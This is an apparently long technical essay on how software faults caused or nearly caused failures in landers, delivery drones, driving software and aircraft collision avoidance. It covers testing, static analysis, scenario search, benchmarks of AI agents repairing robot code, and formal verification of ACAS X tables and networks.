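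The radar then measured the distance *r* to the ground along the capsule's axis. To convert this into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle *θ* between that axis and the vertical:

*h* = *r* × cos *θ*

The capsule was hanging almost straight, so its true height was nearly equal to *r*. But the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so at a true height of 3.7 kilometres, the software would have calculated a height of about −3.6 kilometres, well below the surface of Mars.

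A consistency check detected that the radar and the inertial unit disagreed. The engineers who designed the check had considered only radar failures, but the radar was working correctly. They had also reasoned that the capsule could not land without radar, so after five seconds of disagreement the software accepted the radar data and continued combining it with the wrong angle.

From there the rules ran as written. The height was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released it and started the thrusters. The rule for stopping them used the sum of the capsule's potential and kinetic energy, which per kilogram is

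*E* = *g* × *h* + *v*²/2.

At an assumed speed of 100 metres per second, Schiaparelli's kinetic energy would be 5,000 joules per kilogram. A height of −3,600 metres gives a potential energy of about −13,300 joules per kilogram, so the sum was far below any sensible threshold for shutting off the thrusters. They stopped after 3 seconds, the shortest burn the software allowed, instead of firing for about 30. The lander then fell for 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

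Tolker-Nielsen identifies the length of time the flag stayed set as the fundamental cause. Nobody had measured this time when the unit was delivered, and the prime contractor, rather than the supplier, provided the mathematical model used to simulate the unit. As with the legs of Mars Polar Lander, the software depended on a hardware property that the people writing and testing it did not know.

The inquiry also blames a parachute model that underestimated how rough the ride would be. It left out the rapid changes in the parachute's area that occur at supersonic speed. When NASA and JPL ran their own model after the crash, many simulated parachute openings exceeded the unit's maximum.

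If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, according to Tolker-Nielsen, Schiaparelli would probably have landed and nobody would have found the other weaknesses. The investigators also found a wrong sign in the rotation rate assumed during saturation, caused by an incomplete requirement. Tests after the flight showed that this bug made no difference, since a large error in either direction would have ruined the landing.

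### HAKUTO-R: a correct reading that the software threw away

Unlike Schiaparelli, whose software accepted an impossible altitude, the Moon lander on the Japanese company ispace's HAKUTO-R mission crashed because its software rejected a correct altitude reading.

The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres on 26 April 2023. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), it flew over a cliff about 3 kilometres high, the rim of a crater. The measured height rose sharply as the ground dropped away. The gap between the measured height and the software's own estimate exceeded the allowed limit, so the software treated the altimeter as faulty and blocked its readings from then on.

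The lander finished braking as programmed, upright and slower than 1 metre per second, but its estimated height was zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed another 83 minutes to reach the ground, longer than the whole descent until then. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

The cliff accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres. The company does not explain the rest, but an estimate tends to drift without corrections from an altimeter, and this may have added to the error.

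The filter worked as designed when it rejected a reading far from the estimate. Ispace had included it so that a broken altimeter could not disrupt the landing. The company says that the software "did not perform as expected", which is true only of the outcome. In the terms of ISO's standard on intended functionality, the software had a functional insufficiency, and the crater rim was its triggering condition.

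The rim lay under the flight path because the company had changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021. Engineers simulated the landing many times, but the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The new landing site therefore undermined the rule for when to trust a sensor, even though nobody had changed the rule.

### The two errors of a plausibility filter

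A plausibility filter compares a measurement *z* with a predicted value *p* and accepts it only if the gap is no larger than a threshold *T*:

accept if |*z* − *p*| ≤ *T*

The filter can reject a true reading or accept a false one. Adjusting *T*, the largest difference it allows between predicted and measured height, reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lander predicts a height of 6 kilometres, then crosses a rim, and its altimeter correctly measures 9. The filter rejects this reading if *T* is below 3 kilometres. But if a broken altimeter produces errors spread evenly between −5 and +5 kilometres, the filter accepts a share *T*/5 of the faulty readings, so raising *T* means accepting more of them.

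| Largest gap accepted | True reading of 9 km at the rim | Share of faulty readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | rejected | 10% |
| 2 km | rejected | 40% |
| 3.5 km | accepted | 70% |
| 0.5 km, with the rim included in the prediction | accepted | 10% |

The filter must accept gaps of at least 3 kilometres to let the true reading through, and a filter that loose stops very few faults. A false reading of 9 kilometres over flat ground is the same number as a true one over the crater floor, so no threshold can separate them. If the lander accepts the false reading, it will brake too late.

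The last row of the table avoids the dilemma by improving the prediction. If a map shows that the ground is about to drop by 3 kilometres, the software can predict a reading close to 9, and a tight threshold works. But the map has to match the route, so a team that changes the landing site also has to change the prediction. The late change on HAKUTO-R suggests how easily that can go wrong.

Another option is for the filter to accept a rejected altimeter again after, say, ten seconds of consistent readings. A momentary fault would be gone by then, while a real change in terrain, such as the crater floor, would still appear in the readings. This would probably have helped HAKUTO-R, whose software kept blocking the altimeter after the lander passed the rim. However, the filter would also accept an altimeter stuck at one wrong value, because its readings would be consistent too.

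After the Schiaparelli crash, Tolker-Nielsen recommended that the software check whether the height is negative. This check needs no threshold and cannot reject a true reading, because a lander still above the ground never has a negative height. The same recommendation includes a check on sudden changes, since a height cannot go from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second. That was also sound advice for Schiaparelli, but a general limit on jumps would be close to the filter that brought down HAKUTO-R, because a jump of 3 kilometres is unusual but possible.

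Software that rejects a value must also determine what the machine does next. Schiaparelli could not hover while engineers worked out a response. The inquiry board believed the capsule might still have landed after the saturation if its software had included a backup mode that used the radar to make a new estimate of its orientation. Tolker-Nielsen links shortcuts in how the software handled failures to the project's constant shortage of money and a launch date that was hard to move.

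### Amazon's MK30: an update and a missing switch

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Each cut power to its six propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet (66 metres) and the other at 183 feet (56 metres), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Nobody was hurt.

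The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, attributed the crashes to a software update. For one of them (record WPR25LA063), RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the board's probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes a statement to the New York Post in which the board gave the same explanation for both drones. The drones had wrongly determined that they had touched down. The fault was therefore a regression, as in the later case of Waymo's robotaxis and school buses.

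Reports conflict on whether it was raining. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more easily confused by it. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that, according to the board's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The record for WPR25LA063 does not settle this, because its probable cause does not mention rain and its weather entry, "VMC", means only that visibility and cloud were good enough to fly by sight. The update and the false altitude are well supported, but it remains doubtful that rain was the trigger.

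The other dispute concerns the squat switches, which Amazon had removed. These were metal prongs on the underside of the previous model, the MK27, that pushed in on contact with the ground. The MK27 had two of them and a lidar, and one of Claims Journal's unnamed sources said that it confirmed a landing when two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading at 66 metres would not have been enough by itself to confirm a landing. Three people familiar with the crashes thought that the switches might have prevented them.

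Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

Kudrna is right that a different drone might have failed differently. For instance, two switches jammed by mud could outvote a correct lidar. The switches were also less necessary on the MK30, which drops its parcels from about 13 feet (4 metres) and no longer has to land in customers' gardens. But for this fault the critics have the stronger case, because two working switches would have outvoted the faulty lidar. Amazon's remedy relies on the same principle, since the company says it now combines several sensor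 inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes on 12 March 2025. By then Amazon had also paused customer deliveries, which it said was mainly because dust could disturb an altitude sensor. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, the company tested its improvements on more than 5,000 flights before deliveries resumed. Later that year MK30s hit a crane in Arizona and an internet cable in Texas, but FLYING lists no further false touchdowns.

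This is encouraging, but 5,000 flights are too few to show that a fault is very rare. Even if none of them had failed, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of flights, or about 1 in 1,700. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, and at that failure rate 300,000 of them would fail each year. The true rate is presumably far lower, but the evidence for that must come from something other than test flights, such as an analysis of which combinations of sensor faults could still produce a false landing.

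### Inputs that would have exposed the faults

A tester could have found the Mars Polar Lander error by switching one leg sensor on for 30 milliseconds at a simulated height of 1,500 metres, switching it off and letting the descent continue. The engines would have stopped at 40 metres every time. The test is cheap and needs no Martian conditions, but someone has to know that such pulses occur. JPL recommended that test plans always include brief false signals, so including them would no longer depend on whether a particular engineer attended a meeting. It also recommended repeating any test whose set-up turns out to have been wrong.

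More runs of Schiaparelli's ordinary landing simulation would probably not have revealed the error, because it modelled the motion under the parachute as too gentle. On the test bench with real electronics, engineers could not feed rotation into the inertial unit while the guidance software was running. They could still have bypassed both limitations by giving the landing logic a height of −3 kilometres, and they would have seen it release the parachute and stop the thrusters. A tester could try this without knowing anything about supersonic parachutes or predicting how a negative height might arise.

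HAKUTO-R needed a simulated flight over the real terrain on the way to its new landing site, with the altimeter filter running. Its engineers already had a suitable type of simulation, but they used the wrong terrain in it. Repeating all the simulations after the site changed would have exposed the fault only if the engineers had also replaced the terrain.

For the MK30, the natural test was to spray water through the lidar's beam with the updated software running and the propellers disconnected. This test might have found nothing if there was no rain that day. Replaying lidar recordings from earlier flights through both versions of the software would have been more likely to find the fault, because it would have shown any moment when the new version reported a landing in mid-air, whatever the cause. A flight test at a closed range eventually exposed the fault, but two drones were lost.

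## Programming errors in the driving software Apollo and Autoware

Accident inquiries cover only the faults that did damage, but developers find and fix most programming errors before that happens. The open-source driving systems Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, from the Autoware Foundation, have public records of these fixes, which researchers have used to count the errors that occur in ordinary development.

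### 499 bugs up to 2019

Garcia and colleagues examined the 16,851 commits (recorded changes to the code) made to Apollo and Autoware up to July 2019. They selected accepted changes labelled with words such as "fix" or "defect", and two people independently classified each one. They found 499 bugs, with 13 root causes and 20 symptoms, across 18 software components.

The last column of the table gives the total number of bugs that affected how the car drove, such as its speed, path, lane position or handling of traffic lights.

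| Root cause | Bugs | Share | Affected driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 139 | 27.9% | 70 |
| Wrong configuration | 136 | 27.3% | 5 |
| Wrong documentation | 49 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Wrong value assigned | 47 | 9.4% | 17 |
| Wrong condition | 30 | 6.0% | 17 |
| Wrong calculation | 29 | 5.8% | 14 |
| Missing condition | 20 | 4.0% | 9 |
| Six other causes | 49 | 9.8% | 8 |

Configuration errors are nearly as common as wrong algorithms, but 79 of the 136 only prevented developers from compiling or installing the software. Wrong and missing conditions are much rarer, but more than half of them changed how the car drove. Fixing a wrong or missing condition usually took 20 lines of code or fewer, whereas fixing a wrong algorithm took 104 on average.

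The most common symptoms were build errors (16.2%), logic errors that often had no visible effect yet (11.4%) and software crashes (10.6%). 140 bugs (28%) affected driving. Of these, 42 concerned speed control, 30 trajectory, 25 lane position and 9 turning. Planning code contained 90 of the 140, although researchers testing driving software had concentrated on object detection.

These figures also depend on what developers noticed and chose to fix. Apollo accounts for 100 of the 140 driving bugs, but Garcia and colleagues caution that its developers may have looked harder for them. Only five of the 499 reports explicitly mentioned safety or security.

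### Two corrections, line by line

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, print several real corrections. This one, slightly simplified, comes from code that receives signal readings from two sources:

```
if (msg.stamp - latest_perception_msg.stamp > perception_time_tolerance) {
    latest_external_msg.signals.clear();      // removed
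    latest_perception_msg.signals.clear();    // added
}
```

The first line calculates how much older the last message from the car's own perception is than the message that just arrived. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the perception message is out of date, and the program should erase its contents. The old second line erased the external message instead.

Suppose the signals are traffic lights and the tolerance is one second. The car's camera reported green four seconds ago, and a roadside transmitter has just reported red. The faulty code would delete the red report and keep the green one. Both variables exist and hold the same kind of data, so the code compiles and runs without raising an error.

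The second correction concerns the point where the car has to stop. The planner stores its path as a list of points, each with a speed, and then smooths it:

```
overwriteStopPoint(clipped, smoothed);        // added
smoothed.insert(front, passed_points);
overwriteStopPoint(resampled, smoothed);      // removed
```

Smoothing can blur the exact place where the speed should reach zero, so `overwriteStopPoint` copies the stop from an unsmoothed path into the smoothed one. The middle line puts the points already behind the car back at the front of the list. The old program added these points first and then copied the stop from the longer path. The new one copies the stop from a clipped path before adding them. According to Chen and colleagues, this places the stop more precisely. They do not describe what the car did before the fix, but a list that includes points behind the car gives the function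 more chances to match the wrong point.

### What still needed fixing by 2023

The 2019 counts are out of date because Autoware's developers began restructuring it in late 2022. Chen and colleagues extended the record to November 2023 and classified 1,331 fixes, 993 of them in Autoware. They sorted the fixes into 15 syntactic patterns, which describe how the code changed, and 27 semantic patterns, which describe what the change did for the system.

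The most common syntactic fixes changed how one part of the program calls another (23.9%) or changed a condition (18.3%). The most common semantic fixes corrected path planning (22.9%) or how data passes through the program (13.6%). Both fixes above involve using the wrong data or using it at the wrong moment. Developers changed obstacle avoidance 98 times, stopping and parking 88 times, speed handling 76 times and lane-change rules 60 times.

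Chen and colleagues consider wrong algorithms especially hard to eliminate. Fixes for these faults used 23 of the 27 semantic patterns, so there is no standard repair for them, although the study did not measure how long repairs took. The study may understate the difficulty because it included only fixes confined to a single file, which would exclude a fault that required changes throughout the planner.

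For comparison, the ROBUST collection contains 221 bugs from seven systems built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools for connecting the programs in a robot. Autoware also uses ROS. ROBUST includes the faulty versions, packaged so that others can rebuild and run them. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), only 15 of the 156 fixed bugs in ROBUST that appear when the software runs came with a test. For the other 141, a researcher can run the faulty program but has no ready-made way to check that a repair works.

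### Querying the code

CodeQL is a static analysis tool, like the abstract interpreters in the Patriot section, but it searches for patterns that someone has described instead of calculating bounds on every value. It converts the code into a database that records each expression, the order in which statements can run, and where each value goes. An engineer then queries this database for the patterns.

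Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran CodeQL on 20 releases of Autoware, Apollo and AirSim, a Microsoft simulator for drones and cars. One query looked for conditions that add two numbers without allowing for overflow. It found this in Autoware:

```
if (roi.x_offset + roi.width > width) {
    roi.width = width - roi.x_offset;
}
```

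The code trims a rectangle that extends past the right edge of an image. If the numbers are 32-bit unsigned integers, they run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then wrap to 0. If an earlier step puts the rectangle's left edge 6 pixels left of the image, the program stores 4,294,967,290, because an unsigned integer cannot hold −6. Adding a width of 100 wraps the sum to 94, which is less than the image's width. The program therefore does not trim the rectangle, and its left edge stays about four billion pixels to the right.

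Cheng and colleagues reported two such problems to Autoware, whose developers fixed both within a month. They also submitted four issues to Apollo but describe no fixes for them. Queries in 37 categories found 12 kinds of weakness across the three projects. Possible integer overflows made up 59.6% of the findings and poorly checked inputs 16.1%. Weaknesses usually remained in the code for more than six months.

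Most of the errors that Cheng and colleagues found were in code that handles sensor data, especially from lidar, whereas Garcia and colleagues found most driving bugs in planning. Part of the difference comes from the queries Cheng and colleagues used, which they took mainly from lists of security weaknesses. A general query also cannot detect that a program erases the wrong one of two valid messages. An engineer would have to write the rule for choosing between them into the query, and anyone who knew that rule well enough to do so might not have made the mistake.

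Queries are better at finding other copies of a known fault. According to Skeel, the Patriot's programmers forgot to replace the old time conversion in some places, and a query could have listed those places.

### Searching for a scene that goes wrong

Finding a planning bug usually requires running the planner. Engineers can let a program search for a traffic scene that exposes one:

1. Describe a scene with a few numbers, such as another car's speed and starting position, and generate several random versions.
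2. Run each version in a closed-loop simulation with the driving software in control.
3. Score each run by how close it came to breaking a rule. For collisions, the score can be the smallest gap between the vehicles at any moment, so zero means a crash.
4. Keep the scenes with the lowest scores and change their numbers slightly.
5. Repeat until a score reaches zero or the computing time runs out.

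In an invented example, three random scenes produce smallest gaps of 6.0, 2.5 and 4.1 metres. The program keeps the second scene and reruns it with the other car slightly slower and then slightly faster, which gives gaps of 3.0 and 1.4 metres. It continues with the faster car. This method usually needs far fewer runs than random testing, because even a run without a crash shows which changes bring a crash closer. Researchers use related searches to find images that cause errors in trained networks such as TaxiNet.

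The search can only find problems that its score measures, in scenes that its parameters can describe. If no parameter describes a cyclist, the search cannot add one to the scene, however long it runs. A low score can also be another vehicle's fault, for instance when a simulated car hits the tested vehicle while it is standing still.

A tool called PlanFuzz found a fault in the planner of Apollo 7.0. The car braked and stayed behind two stopped vehicles although there was enough room to drive between them. A score based only on the car's distance from other vehicles would not have revealed this fault, because that distance does not shrink while the car is stationary.

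### From an accident to a setting

After a search produces a recording of an accident, someone still has to find the cause. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that automates part of this work. They collected 184 cases from published searches and kept the 144 relevant to safety, of which 128 involved Apollo and 16 involved LAV, a research system. They grouped the cases into 12 types.

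In one type of accident, with 37 cases, Apollo hit a slowly moving car. ROCAS replayed such an accident in simulation and looked for the smallest change to the surroundings that would prevent the collision. Raising the other car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 metres per second was enough. ROCAS then compared the messages that Apollo's modules had exchanged in the two runs and traced the difference to the prediction module. Finally, it restored the original scene and varied only that module's settings. Lowering `still_obstacle_speed_threshold` from 0.99 to 0.50 prevented the collision. Apollo had treated the car as stationary because its speed was just below the original threshold of 0.99 metres per second.

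Apollo has 1,114 settings. Feng and colleagues report that ROCAS reduced the number to search by 85.8% on average, though that figure appears to give equal weight to each of Apollo's four main modules. Five of Apollo's seven accident types began in planning, which has 222 settings, so the reduction for those types was about 80%. The search still needed this reduction to succeed. The last step took 1.7 hours on average, while a search through all the settings found nothing in 12 hours. For two accident types, with a total of seven cases, ROCAS found no setting that prevented the accident. In one type, other vehicles hit the car from the side or behind, and in the other, the car had no feasible route to its destination.

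Changing a setting can prevent an accident even when the fault lies elsewhere. In one case, LAV stopped in a roundabout because a red truck resembled a red traffic light. Its neural network put the probability that it should brake at about 0.2, and the car braked at anything above 0.1. ROCAS identified the threshold, but the mistake about the truck was in the network. For another type of accident, in which LAV obeyed the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the same threshold to 0.9. A car with that setting might well drive through a real red light. Feng and colleagues found that the new settings performed better on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, but these results are probably weak evidence of how the settings would perform at junctions in general. The researchers leave it to engineers to work out why a setting matters and how to fix it.

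### Who decides what the right manoeuvre was?

In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a result is correct. Collisions and program crashes are easy to judge. Whether a car should have overtaken a slow lorry or waited behind it is much harder to judge, because both can be acceptable and the written requirements seldom specify which is correct. Tuzikov (2026), in *RoboBugBench*, describes correct robot behaviour as a range of acceptable trajectories, which can also vary slightly between runs of the same simulation.

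Testers can sometimes check whether two runs relate as they should without knowing the right answer for either. For example, if they rotate the whole simulated world by 90 degrees, the robot's path should rotate with it. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) includes this check in a test of robot repairs. The check can expose a mistake in converting coordinates, but it won't catch a robot that always turns too wide, because the robot will also turn too wide in the rotated world.

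Tuzikov built an oracle for Nav2, the navigation software of ROS 2, from measurements such as distance to the goal, speed and collisions. Because a robot can avoid collisions by never moving, each bug also comes with an ordinary mission that a repaired robot must complete. Tuzikov tested the oracle with 11 fake repairs that hid a failure without fixing it, and the oracle accepted all of them.

In one of these bugs, an operator could set a number to zero while the robot was running, and the program would then divide by it. The proper repair raises the number to a permitted minimum. The fake repair accepted the new value, reported success and stored it in a variable that no other code reads. This stopped the crash, but the operator could no longer change the setting. The robot drove no differently on the test missions.

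A statistical comparison over several runs caught 4 of the 11 fake repairs and rejected none of the five genuine ones. A looser threshold caught 7 but rejected one genuine repair. The remaining fakes looked the same as genuine repairs in everything the oracle measured, so more runs would not help. To catch them, testers would have to record more of the program's internal state, such as the value the robot actually used.

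### Repairs by AI agents

Tuzikov used this oracle to test how well AI models repair robot software. Three Anthropic models had one attempt at each of 33 real Nav2 bugs. They received a description of the failure and the relevant source files, but could not run the code. The oracle accepted 8 repairs from Claude Sonnet 5 (24%), 10 from Opus 5 (30%) and 12 from Fable 5 (36%). The models succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts on bugs judged mainly by whether the program kept running, and in 18 of 81 attempts on bugs judged by how the robot behaved.

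These rates could be too high because the oracle accepts fake repairs. They could also be too low because each repair had to pass three simulated runs, and a correct repair that passes 90% of runs will pass three in a row only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

The failed attempts also show what kinds of errors AI models make when they write robot code. Of the 99 patches, 98 compiled, but 66 ran without fixing the failure, and two more failed to fix it and also broke something that had worked. A compiler would catch almost none of these mistakes, and a general CodeQL query would probably miss most of them.

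Newer models did much better in Dan's tests on 97 real bugs from Nav2, the drone autopilot ArduPilot and a ROS library for converting coordinates. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 88, GPT 6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired 85 each, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 repaired 74. Better models may not explain all of the difference from Tuzikov's results. Dan's agents could search the code and run tests, and a repair counted if it passed the developers' own tests. The models may also have seen some of the original fixes in training, since these are public.

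Dan also planted faults in the software of a simulated robot, which made it possible to count the ones that agents left behind. In one example, the robot steered back towards its route at a tenth of the correct strength, and a cap on its speed command that slowed it down in turns had been deleted. Opus 5.5 corrected the steering but did not restore the cap. The robot then passed every test because it turned quickly enough for the missing cap not to matter. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the missing cap had become a dormant fault.

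On 50 tasks with two planted faults each, Opus produced 49 repairs that passed every check, but only 17 of them removed both faults. The test itself partly explains this. Of the 32 faults left behind, 18 were constants whose correct values the documentation did not give, and the instructions had asked for minimal fixes. When the documentation stated the correct form of every such hidden fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 passing repairs.

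The agents had more trouble finding a cause from the robot's behaviour alone. Given a list of possible causes and a set of measurements, but no code, Opus named the right cause in 38 of 94 tasks. When Dan added what the simulator would produce under each possible cause, Opus was right in all 94. It then only had to match the measurements to the simulator's output, so the result is little evidence of reasoning. But it is some reason to give a repair agent a simulator in which it can test possible causes, much as ROCAS replays an accident with one setting changed.

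## ACAS X: proving properties of an aircraft collision avoidance system

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing as a successor to TCAS, the system that large airliners carry. Researchers have used mathematical proofs to look for faults in ACAS X, and found unsafe advice in a lookup table and in neural networks trained to copy one. Both were development versions, so the advice had not harmed anyone.

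### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The version of ACAS X for large aircraft is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. It gives the pilot vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and reports "clear of conflict" when the pilot does not need to do anything. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes the core of the system as a table that holds a score for each advisory in each of many situations.

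To make the table, engineers first write a model of an encounter. It specifies how likely each situation is to follow from another, given the advisory. They also choose penalties: a large one for a near collision and a small one for each advisory, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. An optimisation method called dynamic programming then computes the scores. In its standard form, the calculation is

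*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the score of advisory *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the immediate penalty, *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and "max" takes the highest score available in *s*′. The program starts at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. In flight, the system interpolates between the stored situations and issues the advisory with the highest score.

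Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an advisory. If silence leaves a 0.5% chance of a near collision, it scores −50 on average. If a "climb" advisory reduces that chance to 0.01%, it scores −2, so the system issues it. When the other aircraft is far away and the chance of a near collision without an advisory is only 0.005%, silence scores −0.5. The system then stays silent, because any advisory would score −1 or lower. People chose the penalties, the probabilities and the spacing of the stored situations instead of writing a rule for when to climb, and a mistake in any of these choices would change the advice.

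### Comparing the table with proved safe regions

The table was too large and complicated to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues worked out where the other aircraft can be for a given advisory to be safe, proved the result, and checked whether the table's advice agreed with it.

Take "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The pilot has to accelerate upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then keep climbing at least that fast. These minimum values define the lowest path the aircraft can take. Let *n*(*t*) be the height it has gained on the other aircraft after *t* seconds on this path. If the other aircraft starts at horizontal distance *r* and relative height *h*, in feet, and approaches head-on at speed *r*ᵥ, the advisory is safe if at every moment

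|*r* − *r*ᵥ*t*| > 500 or *h* < *n*(*t*) − 100.

In words, the other aircraft is always either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. Climbing harder only increases the vertical gap. The researchers proved this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The proof holds for all speeds, distances and accelerations, so it can still be used when the table changes.

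In a first comparison, published in 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked 4,461,600 head-on situations in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory. The table's advisory failed the condition in 44,306 of them, or 1.0% (the paper's figure of 1.2% does not match its counts). In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

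In one of the failures, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approach each other at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. The other is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. If both keep their vertical speeds, the pilot's aircraft climbs 660 feet while the other descends to 100 feet above the pilot's starting height, and they pass 560 feet apart. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity gains only about 68 more feet, and the aircraft pass 32 feet apart. Unless ACAS X changes its advice in time, following that advice creates the danger.

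The second comparison covered all 648 billion situations stored in a later version of the table, which took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. Under the strict condition, an advisory had to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. About 15 billion of the 196 billion situations tested this way failed, nearly 8%. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X is designed to start with mild advice and strengthen it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a looser condition, which requires only that a later advisory can still prevent the near collision. Depending on the assumed pilot response, between 32 million (0.005%) and 899 million (0.14%) of all situations in the table failed this condition although a safe alternative existed.

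In one such case, the other aircraft is 300 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 2,000. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent that ACAS X can order is 2,500 feet per minute, so the pilot cannot descend fast enough to stay below the other aircraft. "Do not descend" would have been a safe first advisory.

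Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because ACAS X also interpolates between stored situations and they did not check the interpolated values. The ACAS X team had independently found the "do not climb" problem in simulations and was correcting it, which is some evidence that the problem was real and that simulation can find such faults. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later continued this line of proof with a logic for games in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*.

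### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises either "clear of conflict" or a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes replacing the table with neural networks that need about a thousandth of the storage.

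This is supervised learning, but the labels are unusual because an optimisation computed them. Each example is a situation from the table, labelled with the scores computed for it. This avoids errors caused by annotators' fatigue or disagreement, and engineers can compare the network with the table at every stored situation. But the network will learn any bad scores in the table along with the good ones. Training can also introduce new errors, since the network only approximates the table and also has to give answers between its entries.

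The engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance *ρ* to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle *θ* at which it appears, its relative heading *ψ*, and the two speeds. The network outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) between its inputs and outputs. A ReLU adds up weighted inputs and returns the sum if it is positive (the unit is then "active") or zero if it is not ("inactive").

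### A network with two units, checked by hand

A much smaller network shows what a verifier does. It has one input *x* between 0 and 10 and computes the score for "clear of conflict" with two ReLUs:

*y* = max(0, *x* − 4) + max(0, 6 − *x*)

Suppose that the only other advisory, a turn, always scores 1. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, so it always advises a turn if *y* never falls below 1. Testing values of *x* one by one cannot prove that *y* stays at or above 1, because there are infinitely many values. A verifier instead searches each combination of active and inactive units for a counterexample, an *x* with *y* < 1.

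| First unit | Second unit | Possible *x* | Score *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 4 to 6 | (*x* − 4) + (6 − *x*) = 2 |
| active | inactive | 6 to 10 | *x* − 4, at least 2 |
| inactive | active | 0 to 4 | 6 − *x*, at least 2 |
| inactive | inactive | none, since *x* cannot be both below 4 and above 6 | |

Within each row the network is a linear formula, which a standard method can solve exactly. No row contains a score below 1, so the property holds for every *x*. If the turn had scored 3 instead, the first row would have contained a counterexample, such as *x* = 5 with a score of 2.

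Two units give four cases, and each further unit doubles the number, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many of these can be ruled out when the property concerns only a limited range of inputs. In the two-unit example, if *x* lies between 7 and 10, the first unit is always active and the second always inactive, which leaves one of the four cases.

### What Reluplex proved about the networks

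*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, and at first allows the units to have inconsistent inputs and outputs. It then repairs the inconsistent units one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five attempts to repair it. As it narrows the possible values, it finds other units that can only be active or only be inactive, and these need no splitting. Often it had to split only about 10% of the units. It will still be too slow for some networks, because the paper also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, a class of problems for which no known method is efficient in every case.

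They tested ten properties. One of them, *φ*₃, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching:

if 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*own ≥ 980 and *v*int ≥ 960,
then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in a total of 7.8 hours.

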